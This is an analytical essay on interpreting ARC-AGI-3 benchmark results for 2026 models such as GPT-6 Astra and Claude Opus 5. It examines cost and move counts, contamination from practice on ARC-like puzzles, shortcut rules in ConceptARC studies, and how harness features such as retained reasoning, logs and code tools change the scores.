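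ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. Astra's bill is about 500,000 times higher, but that ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency, because the bill includes hardware, staff and whatever margin OpenAI charges, while the brain estimate covers only energy. A fair comparison would require knowing how much electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize does not report.

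### Separate counts for experience, computation and money

A claim of efficient adaptation needs to report the score along with how much experience the system used during the test, how much computation it performed and what it cost to run. If one of two systems with the same score made fewer moves, that suggests it learned faster, unless it also used much more computation, which suggests that it replaced exploration with search. A lower price alone doesn't show that a system is better at learning.

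*PRO-LONG* partly follows this practice by reporting billed tokens and cost alongside scores. With GPT-5.5 it scored 41.2% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly below the previous best of 45.1%, but used 5.8 times fewer tokens. A leaderboard with only scores would not show that difference. The 97.4% it reports for Claude Fable 5 comes from the better of two runs, so a full account of experience would include the moves from both.

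Move counts would also be more informative if they separated learning a game from carrying out a plan. ARC Prize estimates how many moves a game requires once a player fully understands it. If a level requires 20 moves, and people take 50 while a model takes 25, the model uses half as many moves in total but only 5 beyond the minimum, compared with 30 for people. A difference that large could mean that the model learned exceptionally quickly, or that the game was more familiar to it than to people.

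The most useful experiment for Astra would be to limit the total tokens it can use per game, including hidden reasoning, and lower the limit step by step. If Astra still needed fewer moves than people at a low limit, its advantage would come mostly from working out the rules quickly. If it began to need many more moves, its low move counts in September would have depended substantially on computation that the score doesn't count.

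## Whether the tasks were new to the model and solved by the intended rules

A model that solves a puzzle cheaply and in few moves may still have been trained on thousands like it. It may also have found the right answer with a rule the designers didn't intend, one that would fail on a slightly different puzzle. Either would weaken the case that a high score reflects an ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

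### Three grades of novelty

How new a task is depends on how far it differs from what the system met in training. There are roughly three grades.

| Grade | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The test tasks themselves, or near copies | ARC's public evaluation tasks, whose solutions are on GitHub |
| Same kind | Other tasks with the same format and similar rules | ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks, for a model trained on the public ones |
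| New kind | Nothing that closely resembles the tasks | Probably ARC-AGI-3's games, for the models of early 2026 |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses school mathematics to illustrate the middle grade. A model that has seen three problems of one type may need several steps of real reasoning to solve a fourth. After seeing 10,000, it may need only something like muscle memory to solve the next, even though it has never seen that exact problem.

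It is easy to mistake a new example of a familiar task for a new kind of task. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised it. But the game is a sequel, and there are many guides to the original online.

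Nobody can be sure that the tasks were new to a commercial model that scores above 90%, but outsiders can be sure of this for a few other systems. One of these, CompressARC, is described in *ARC Prize 2025*. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is about to answer, though its designers built in some knowledge of grids. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

### How a hidden test can become familiar

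A developer who has never seen the hidden tasks can still prepare a model for them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple procedure:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC format. It might change the gap-filling rule of the invented puzzle so that it works down columns, or joins only blue cells.
2. The model tries to solve the new puzzles and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the failed attempts.
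4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model.

ARC puzzles suit this procedure because a computer can check the answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the procedure can produce millions of tasks, enough to greatly reduce or remove a model's need to adapt during the test. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but does not stop it from learning the kinds of rules the tasks use.

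The library of 50 operations in the section on search allows 125,000 programs of three operations, so a million practice puzzles could cover each program about eight times. They would cover only about one in 300 of the five-operation programs. A model can generalise from one program to similar ones, so it doesn't need to see them all. Still, such practice should help more with ARC-AGI-1, where most rules are short, than with ARC-AGI-2.

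Open research already uses parts of this procedure. NVARC won the 2025 ARC contest with a model of only 4 billion parameters, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. It relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, though it also trained the model during the test.

Synthetic puzzles can also miss much of what makes the real ones hard. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a collection of 95,993 synthetic tasks for training open models on ARC-AGI-2. Some of these tasks contain a colour key, but the key always defines the same six roles in a ten-cell strip at the border. A model can learn this single format, whereas the keys in real ARC-AGI-2 tasks take a new form each time. The collection also has no tasks whose output is larger than the input. Some hidden tasks would therefore resemble those a model had seen in this collection, while others would be quite new to it.

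### ARC Prize's evidence of contamination

In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues said in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning systems were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which". In April, the foundation described the procedure above in *ARC-AGI-3* and wrote, "We believe this has happened". Both papers give the same piece of evidence, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

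ARC's official display shows the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but ARC Prize's prompt does not mention this colour code or ARC-AGI. Gemini still wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." A model that matched ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

The quotation is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included material about ARC, and that the model recognised the format from the digits alone. It is much weaker evidence of practice on synthetic puzzles, because Gemini could have learned the code from any article that lists the colours in order. It also comes from one model, while ARC Prize's claim covers frontier reasoning models in general.

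There is more direct evidence that developers have trained on ARC's public tasks. OpenAI trained o3-preview on them, and *PotARCin* cites a report from Anthropic that it did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. The hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were therefore new to both models but of a familiar kind.

This evidence does not show how many points models gained from practising on ARC-like puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledges that it cannot quantify the effect, and also maintains that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new tasks. Measuring the effect would require the comparison that Marcus wanted for o3, between two versions of a model that differ only in whether they trained on such puzzles.

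### Whether ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are a new kind

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 with this problem in mind. It has few public games, so developers have much less to imitate than they did with ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, and the hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The foundation also wants each game to differ from existing video games.

The designers tested whether two of their own games were too similar by looking for one program that could solve both. They considered the games too similar if that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

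Taken literally, this test is easy to pass. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games is 1,000 lines long. The test rejects the pair only if a single 1,000-line program can solve both. Two games could share 900 lines of their solutions and still pass, because the joint program would need 1,100 lines. The test removes near duplicates, but it doesn't ensure that each game is a new kind of task.

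A developer could also generate lookalike games and train a model on them, a risk that ARC Prize describes. Software can check whether the model has completed a level, as it can check a grid on the older tests. ARC Prize previewed the format in July 2025, almost 14 months before Astra's result, which left time for such training. But good games are harder to produce than good grids, and ARC Prize reports that coming up with ideas for games was often harder than programming them.

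ARC Prize has written that the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. This is true of the individual games unless they leak, but a model could still have practised on similar ones. The foundation's policy is to report only models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It has to rely on developers to tell it whether a model qualifies, because it cannot inspect their training data.

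ARC Prize checked for overfitting on ARC-AGI-1 by comparing public and hidden scores. That comparison doesn't help much with these games, because the public ones are easier by design and even an unprepared model should do better on them.

The models of spring 2026 showed little sign of having practised on similar games. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook one of its games for a different game known from their training data. Astra did not make this mistake on the hidden games. Those games were almost certainly new to Astra individually, but ARC Prize did not say in its announcement whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar ones, so it is unknown whether they were a new kind of task for it. Astra's compact notes could come from such training or from a more general skill at modelling unfamiliar systems.

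### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish between performance, what someone does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. A pupil who has memorised last year's answers may perform well without much competence, while one who knows the subject may perform badly because they can't read the print on the exam paper.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to ARC-style puzzles. The team included Melanie Mitchell, who had asked in December 2024 whether o3 used the abstractions the puzzles are about. They tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 test grids of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1. It has 30 grids for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

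The models had one attempt at each grid and had to return a written rule along with their answer. Members of the team compared each rule by hand with the one that the designers intended, and put it into one of three classes:

- An intended rule uses the concept that the task is about.
- An unintended rule fits the demonstrations, but relies on something else.
- An incorrect rule does not fit the demonstrations.

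In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated this rule in nearly those words. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the demonstrations, but the researchers classed it as unintended. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the demonstrations.

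A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, so the researchers checked whether the stated rules matched the models' answers, including the wrong ones. The rules matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 with text. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to the models' reasoning, though a model could still produce a grid by one method and describe a different one.

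### What the written rules revealed

With the grids given as text and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. With only 480 test grids, this lead is within the margin of error. When o3 could also run Python code, it scored 75.6%. About 27% of its correct answers then came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 32% without Python and about 7% for people, so access to Python does not explain why o3's rate was higher than people's.

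Giving the models images instead of text reversed the pattern. The table shows the results with Python available, as shares of all 480 test grids. The figures for intended rules with text are calculated from Beger and colleagues' published breakdown.

| Model | Right answer, text | Intended rule, text | Right answer, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
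| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place. o3's score for right answers was 46 points lower with images than with text, but its score for finding the intended rule was only 17 points lower. Much of its trouble with images therefore came from seeing or drawing the grids rather than working out the rule.

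In the text results, o3 beat Claude by about 20 points on correct answers, but the two found the intended rule equally often. Claude's score was low partly because some of its answers were in the wrong format, but accepting those would have raised it only to 59.2%.

If the same pattern holds on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where models also receive text, ARC Prize's scores overstate how often models find the intended rules. But Beger and colleagues did not classify rules on those benchmarks, and they acknowledge that ARC's own tasks may be harder to solve with shortcuts.

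### How firm the comparison with people is

The human data came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the puzzles as images. People given rows of digits might also have used shortcuts based on the numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. That assumption can be wrong even if people would use the same shortcuts, but without that test, the comparison between 27% and 7% is weaker.

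The earlier study collected rules only for correct answers, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Even if all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would have risen only to about 26%, still slightly below o3's.

Classifying the rules takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on 85% on average. The models were also inconsistent between attempts. Each model attempted 48 test grids three times, and o3's rules fell into the same class all three times on only 54% of them, though its overall rates were stable. Across o3's text runs at all settings, at least one run had the intended rule for 86% of the test grids, so o3 could often find the intended rule but did not do so reliably.

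The team did not run any of the models at high effort, and all three date from 2025. These percentages do not apply to Astra or other 2026 models.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

Many of the unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. In one task about "above and below", o3 looked for the colour with the largest number, which happened to work because of how the designers had numbered the colours. Beger and colleagues suspected that training on ARC had encouraged this reliance on numbers, so they ran a small experiment on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 at medium effort twice on each version.

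| Benchmark | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The average fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain because it amounts to only about nine of the 120 tasks.

Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to ARC's digits. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Numerical grids appear in many kinds of training data besides ARC, and a zero is a more natural sign for an empty cell than an exclamation mark. Some symbols may also be harder for a model to process in long rows. Shuffling the digits would be a better test, because it would break ARC's colour code while keeping the characters familiar. If scores fell as much with shuffled digits as with other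 symbols, training on ARC's own code would be a more likely cause.

GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when symbols replaced the usual digits, so most of its ability did not depend on the digits. But the experiment cannot detect every benefit of practice, because a model that had trained on thousands of gap-filling puzzles might recognise another one in any notation.

### Using a rule in more than one way

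Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested newer models in *PotARCin* (2026), including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They reasoned that someone who has understood a rule should be able to use it in several ways. For the invented gap-filling puzzle, a model would have to do the following:

- write a program that fills the gaps in any grid
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow the rule
- make up a pair that does
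- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- work back from an output grid to a possible input

On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the proprietary models produced the right output grid 84–89% of the time. The five models in the study each passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of tasks.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the results with what independent errors would produce. More tellingly, they found that models frequently contradicted their own rule, even when they had written it correctly as a program. A model may therefore be able to state a rule but not apply it consistently.

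The team also made 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, on which the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. These low scores don't prove that the models depend on familiar puzzles, because the new tasks are also harder than the public training tasks. The researchers estimate that P-ARC's difficulty lies between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while the public training tasks are probably the easiest part of ARC-AGI-1. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. There is no comparable score for ordinary people, because only team members tried the new tasks, and they only had to produce the output grid.

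### Unintended rules that still generalise

A natural objection to this research is that a rule can be general without being humanlike. Beger and colleagues partly accept this. They do not call unintended rules wrong, and they note that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable in science, such as in the study of proteins.

Some of the researchers' own examples support the reply. Models sometimes decided whether a cell was inside a shape by checking whether a path of empty cells connected it to the edge of the grid. People usually just see whether a cell is inside, but the path method works for any closed shape. The researchers still count this type of rule as unintended.

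Other examples suggest that the intended rules were not always used. A rule that picks the colour with the largest number fails if someone renumbers the colours. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule worked for the demonstrations and all the test grids, but it would fail whenever the bottom shape was hardly covered.

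The 27% figure for o3 therefore includes rules that would generalise well and rules that would break easily, and nobody has counted each kind. Incorrect rules, which did not fit even the demonstrations, make up 6 of the 27 percentage points. The reply weakens the conclusion that o3 lacked general rules in all of these cases, but it doesn't show that its rules were general.

Whether the rule is humanlike matters more for some claims about the score than for others. Someone who only needs the right grid can ignore it. But Chollet presented ARC in 2019 as a measure of a humanlike form of general intelligence, and that claim depends on the kind of abstractions a solver uses.

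### Why success does not reveal its cause

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the psychologist Herbert Roitblat argues that inferring general intelligence from a high score on a test is a logical fallacy, because a method that works only for that test could produce the same score.

He imagines a developer who generates every grid pattern that fits ARC's constraints and pays people to label the rules. A model could then score well by reproducing their labels, but the labellers would have done the abstraction and reasoning. Generating every pattern is impossible, because even a 3 by 3 grid in ten colours has a billion of them. But a year later ARC Prize described a procedure that is a practical version of this, using a sample of the possible puzzles and a program instead of the labellers.

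Roitblat also gives a real precedent involving Bongard problems, in which the solver must say what distinguishes two sets of six drawings. One developer had some success on a simplified version by first training a neural network on a million generated images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat credits most of the system's intelligence to the developer, who had turned an open-ended problem into a fixed set of categories.

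A score cannot prove how a system reached it, but it can be evidence if one explanation makes the score more likely than another. Suppose a model with general ability and a model that has practised on similar puzzles each have a 90% chance of a high score. A high score would not help decide between the two explanations. If practice gave only a 30% chance and general ability still gave 90%, the same score would triple the odds in favour of general ability.

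### Tests that separate practice from general ability

Researchers therefore need tests on which practised models should do worse than generally capable ones. One option is for designers to create a new family of tasks and publish nothing about its format until they have tested the models. They would have to match its difficulty to the older test's by trying both on the same people, so that harder puzzles could not explain a lower score. For Astra, a group unconnected with ARC Prize could build a set of games with different kinds of controls and displays.

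Testers can also change the encoding of existing tasks, which takes less work than writing new ones. For grid puzzles, they can shuffle the digits, replace them with symbols or rotate the grids. For games, they can recolour the screen, mirror it or assign the moves to different keys. A large drop in score would show that the model relied on details that have nothing to do with the rules. A small drop would be less informative, since a model can also be trained on many encodings.

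Testers can also ask the model for its rule, preferably as a program, and run it on new examples. Researchers have written programs that generate such examples for each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks. Checking rules this way avoids the hand classification used in the ConceptARC study and gives full credit to a strange rule that works. In ARC-AGI-3, testers could stop a game after a few levels and ask the model to predict the effects of moves it has not tried. Correct predictions about a new kind of game would be much better evidence of understanding than a completed level.

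## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

The harness, the software around the model, determines how much of an ARC-AGI-3 game the model can still see when it chooses its next move. On the same hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the September result depends partly on the harness.

### One turn in the Standard harness

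At the start of each turn, the model receives the current frame as text, or a short series of frames if something on the screen is moving. It reasons privately, then replies with a move. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the guide to the testing software, a structured reply must contain exactly one action, and the software prompts the model again if the reply is invalid. The game then carries out the move and produces the next frame.

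Between turns, the harness kept the earlier frames, the moves and the model's visible replies, so the model could leave itself notes. The prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

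Suppose a model works out on move 10 that a key rotates a container, and its private reasoning includes three uses for this. If its reply names only the key, then on move 11 it can see that it pressed the key and that the container turned, but it can no longer see the three uses, so it has to work them out again or do without them.

The length limit also matters in long games. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 frames. People need about 50 moves for level 6 of vc33, so if a model took as many, its first moves would drop out of its input before it finished the level.

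### OpenAI's experiment of July 2026

OpenAI started looking at the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, even though it could finish commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, gives the model access to its earlier private reasoning. The second, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it.

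With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI observed that Sol spent less time thinking before each move, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch every time. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

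OpenAI measured the scores itself and had an obvious interest in this outcome. It also didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. But the settings contain no information about the games, and a 25-point gain is too large to dismiss as luck, so Sol could already play these games much better than its official score suggested.

This also makes the very low spring scores harder to interpret. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had both scored under 1%. A model whose reasoning is discarded after every move might well fail as Opus 4.7 did in the paint game, where it never combined what it had learned about two keys. Nobody has rerun those games with the reasoning retained, so it is unclear how many of the failures were caused by the models rather than the software around them.

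Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from the hidden ones, so the experiment did not show that Sol was better. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, might suggest that it did. With the official harness, Sol's hidden score was a little under 60% of its public score. If the same proportion held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the hidden games.

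### Astra with both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the hidden games with its Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which uses the two features OpenAI had tried in July. It ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
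| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness, but those scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

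The Next Web highlighted the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. For these games, being able to build on earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The comparison shows little about how much reasoning helps within the Provider Adapter, though, because scores there were already so close to 100% that more reasoning could barely raise them.

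In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as at low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this surprising result, but it may be due to what the harness keeps. With private reasoning off, Astra has to do any working out in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, it can do some of the work privately, and the harness then deletes that work. The high cost of the run with reasoning off fits this explanation, since longer replies cost more to write and reread. Some of the difference may be chance, because ARC Prize does only one run at each setting. A researcher could use ARC Prize's replays to check whether Astra's visible replies were longer with reasoning off.

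The Provider Adapter gives no hints about the games, such as what the objects on the screen are or what the rules might be, so Astra had to work those out itself. In that sense, the 99.9% belongs to the model more than the word "adapter" might suggest. But the score doesn't show what Astra can do when it has to rely on the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions too.

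### Whether the Standard harness changed over the summer

The rise from Sol's 7.8% in July to Astra's 62.7% in September measures progress between the models only if ARC Prize tested both the same way. The foundation has changed its methods before. For example, it rewrote the standard prompt before testing Opus 4.8. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that it also issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games in April.

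The changelog has no entry after 14 April, so it records no change between July and September. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the changelog covers the software that runs the games, and ARC Prize keeps the software that connects models to the games in a separate repository. The guide to the connecting software describes it as a beta version, which suggests that it is likely to change at some point.

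The published descriptions give somewhat better evidence. OpenAI wrote in July that Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize said in September that the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The two descriptions agree on the most important point, which is what the model keeps from earlier moves. ARC Prize also called the harness a "consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers", though it did not say that it had retested Sol.

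The comparison between Sol and Astra is therefore probably fair, and a small change in the prompt would be unlikely to account for 55 points. Running Sol again with the September version of the software would remove the remaining doubt.

### Claude Opus 5 at 30% and at 100%

The gap between harnesses is even larger for Claude Opus 5. In July, ARC Prize measured its score on the hidden games at 30.16%. Within weeks, outside teams reported scores of about 100% with the same model.

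NVIDIA connected Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had built to write faster code for its graphics processors. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor component that detects when the main agent is stuck and steers it towards other strategies. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler setup, built with an open-source toolkit for AI agents. The software writes every board to a log file, and Opus 5 can search the log and write and run its own programs. The post gives its 99.95% alongside the official 30.16% but does not specify which games produced its score. It reports that the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the number of public games. Outsiders cannot access the hidden games, so the score almost certainly comes from the public set.

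The two outside scores are therefore not comparable with ARC Prize's official one. The official run also used a different reasoning setting from NVIDIA's. In the body of its article, NVIDIA warns against reading the difference in scores as a measure of what AVO contributed. It is less careful in the subtitle, where it claims that the project "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%".

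ARC Prize's documents contradict each other on which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, but the foundation's testing policy states that they are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which is consistent with the paper.

Comparing results on the public games alone is more useful. After Opus 5's official test, The Decoder reported that leading models had together solved six of the 25 with the official harness. Opus 5 solved all 25 with either NVIDIA's or Strands' software. The games were the same, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

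Familiarity with the public games might explain part of the difference. Anyone can play and study them while designing a harness, and Opus 5 came out four months after ARC Prize released them, so they may have been in its training data. ARC Prize showed how little a public score can mean by releasing a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human players' moves. But NVIDIA and Strands did not tell their agents the rules or the goals, and anything Opus 5 had learned about the games in training was also available to it in the official run. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the software, although how much the software would help on unfamiliar games is unknown.

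### What a log and a programming language add

*PRO-LONG* helps to explain why this kind of software works so well, because researchers at Duke University removed its parts one at a time. Its only addition to an ordinary coding agent is a log of every move, every board and the model's plans. Strands based its harness on this design.

The table shows GPT-5.5's scores on the public games with different combinations of log and tools.

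| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Giving the model a log it could only read raised the score no more than giving it a full set of tools without a log. The large gain came from combining the log with the tools. A log can run to 320,000 lines, far more than a model can take in at once, but a short program can pick out every move that changed the score.

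Programs also let the model test its theories. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. Using the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that reproduced how the blocks moved, then used it to search for routes, some more than 50 moves long. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters, the log made little difference.

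The rest of the evidence suggests that the model needs a reliable record of the game, but not necessarily a long memory of its own. When the researchers cut the text that GPT-5.5 could hold at once from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, its score with PRO-LONG did not fall. Deleting the model's own files after every call made almost no difference either. The code that Strands published starts a new agent each time it needs more moves, so it also relies on the log and files to keep a record of the game.

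PRO-LONG's results on the public games have the same weakness as NVIDIA's, because some of the models it used were released after the games. Its comparisons between setups are less affected, because they use the same model in each setup. The log raised the scores of three different models by 15.7 to 21.0 points, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to one model.

PRO-LONG isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also tried it on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single playthrough can take more than 10,000 moves. GPT-5.6 played five consecutive games, with the log carried over from each to the next. Its average best score was 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log.

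The tools matter even without a log. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games in ARC Prize's official test, but 24.0% on the public games as a plain coding agent. The games and move limits also differed, so we can't attribute the increase to the tools alone, but it is larger than the 17 points that the log then added.

Scores from such systems also vary widely between runs. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG averaged 41.2%, but its score rises to 60.1% if the best of five runs is counted for each game. Some teams publish an average or a single run, while others publish the better of two attempts. A reader who doesn't notice this may credit a harness with several points that came from the second attempt.

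### The case for a common minimal setup

ARC Prize designed its official test to exclude most of this software. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that future AGI systems will not need outside help made for a particular task. The people it tested had no training, strategy briefing or tools, so it wanted the models to manage without them too. Because every model uses the same interface, readers can also look to the models to explain differences in score.

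In practice, a harness can also contain its designers' intelligence. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Without a harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both games that the paper reports. With a harness from Duke University, it scored 97.1% on a variant of the first game and still 0% on the second. ARC Prize concluded that success on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen games.

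The two examples don't fully support that conclusion. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, so the harness carried over very well to one unseen game. The examples do show that its help was unreliable, and that Opus 4.6 could read the frames and play at least one game well once it had a suitable way of working.

### The case for the setup that products use

OpenAI argues that a benchmark should test a model as people use it. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. On this view, the official harness tests a model in conditions it was not trained for, and the score predicts little about how the model performs in actual use.

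The objection has some force even if the aim is to compare models, because the same interface can handicap them by different amounts. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that does most of its thinking there loses more than one that writes its plans into its replies. Astra may show this effect within a single model, since it scored better with reasoning off than at low effort. So a difference in Standard scores may partly reflect how much of its thinking each model writes into its replies.

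ARC Prize's principles also support letting models keep their reasoning. Its testing policy is meant to give people and machines the same procedure, and a person still remembers on move 11 what they were thinking on move 10. Code tools are harder to defend on that basis, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

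However, if each company chooses its own settings, readers can't tell whether one model beat another or one company's memory software did. In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, Chollet called these differences between companies "a potential parity issue", which he was willing to tolerate if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He accepted general settings available to every customer, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

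Chollet's distinction is useful, though real systems fall at various points between a general setting and a ready-made solution.

| What the software supplies | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of its own reasoning | Provider Adapter | Discover the rules, plan and choose every move |
| A full record of the game and a way to run code | PRO-LONG | Decide what to look for and write the programs |
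| A prescribed way of working | A harness with a 600-line prompt telling the model to build and update a simulator | Fill in the rules of each game |
| The solution | ARC Prize's replay program | Nothing |

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that writing out intermediate steps began as a technique outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built the idea into o1. Few people would now say that o1's reasoning belongs to a harness. Even the Standard setup does not isolate a model completely, because a company could be running its own tools behind its API, where ARC Prize cannot see them.

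ARC Prize does value progress in harnesses, but rewards it elsewhere. In its 2026 contest, it gave the first milestone prize to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Such code can really improve what a complete system does, but crediting the language model with all of the improvement would be a mistake.

### Varying the model and the harness separately

To separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's, a tester has to run at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, on the same games. The tester can then see what the newer model adds when the harness stays the same, and what the harness adds when the model stays the same. The results published so far cover only some of these combinations.

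| Model, max effort | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% hidden, 13.3% public | 38.3% public; no hidden score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% hidden | 98.6% hidden |

The harness added 25 points to Sol's public score and 36 to Astra's hidden score, while changing the model added 55 in the Standard harness. Both clearly matter, but their effects may not simply add together, because a better memory helps only if the model has produced something useful to store.

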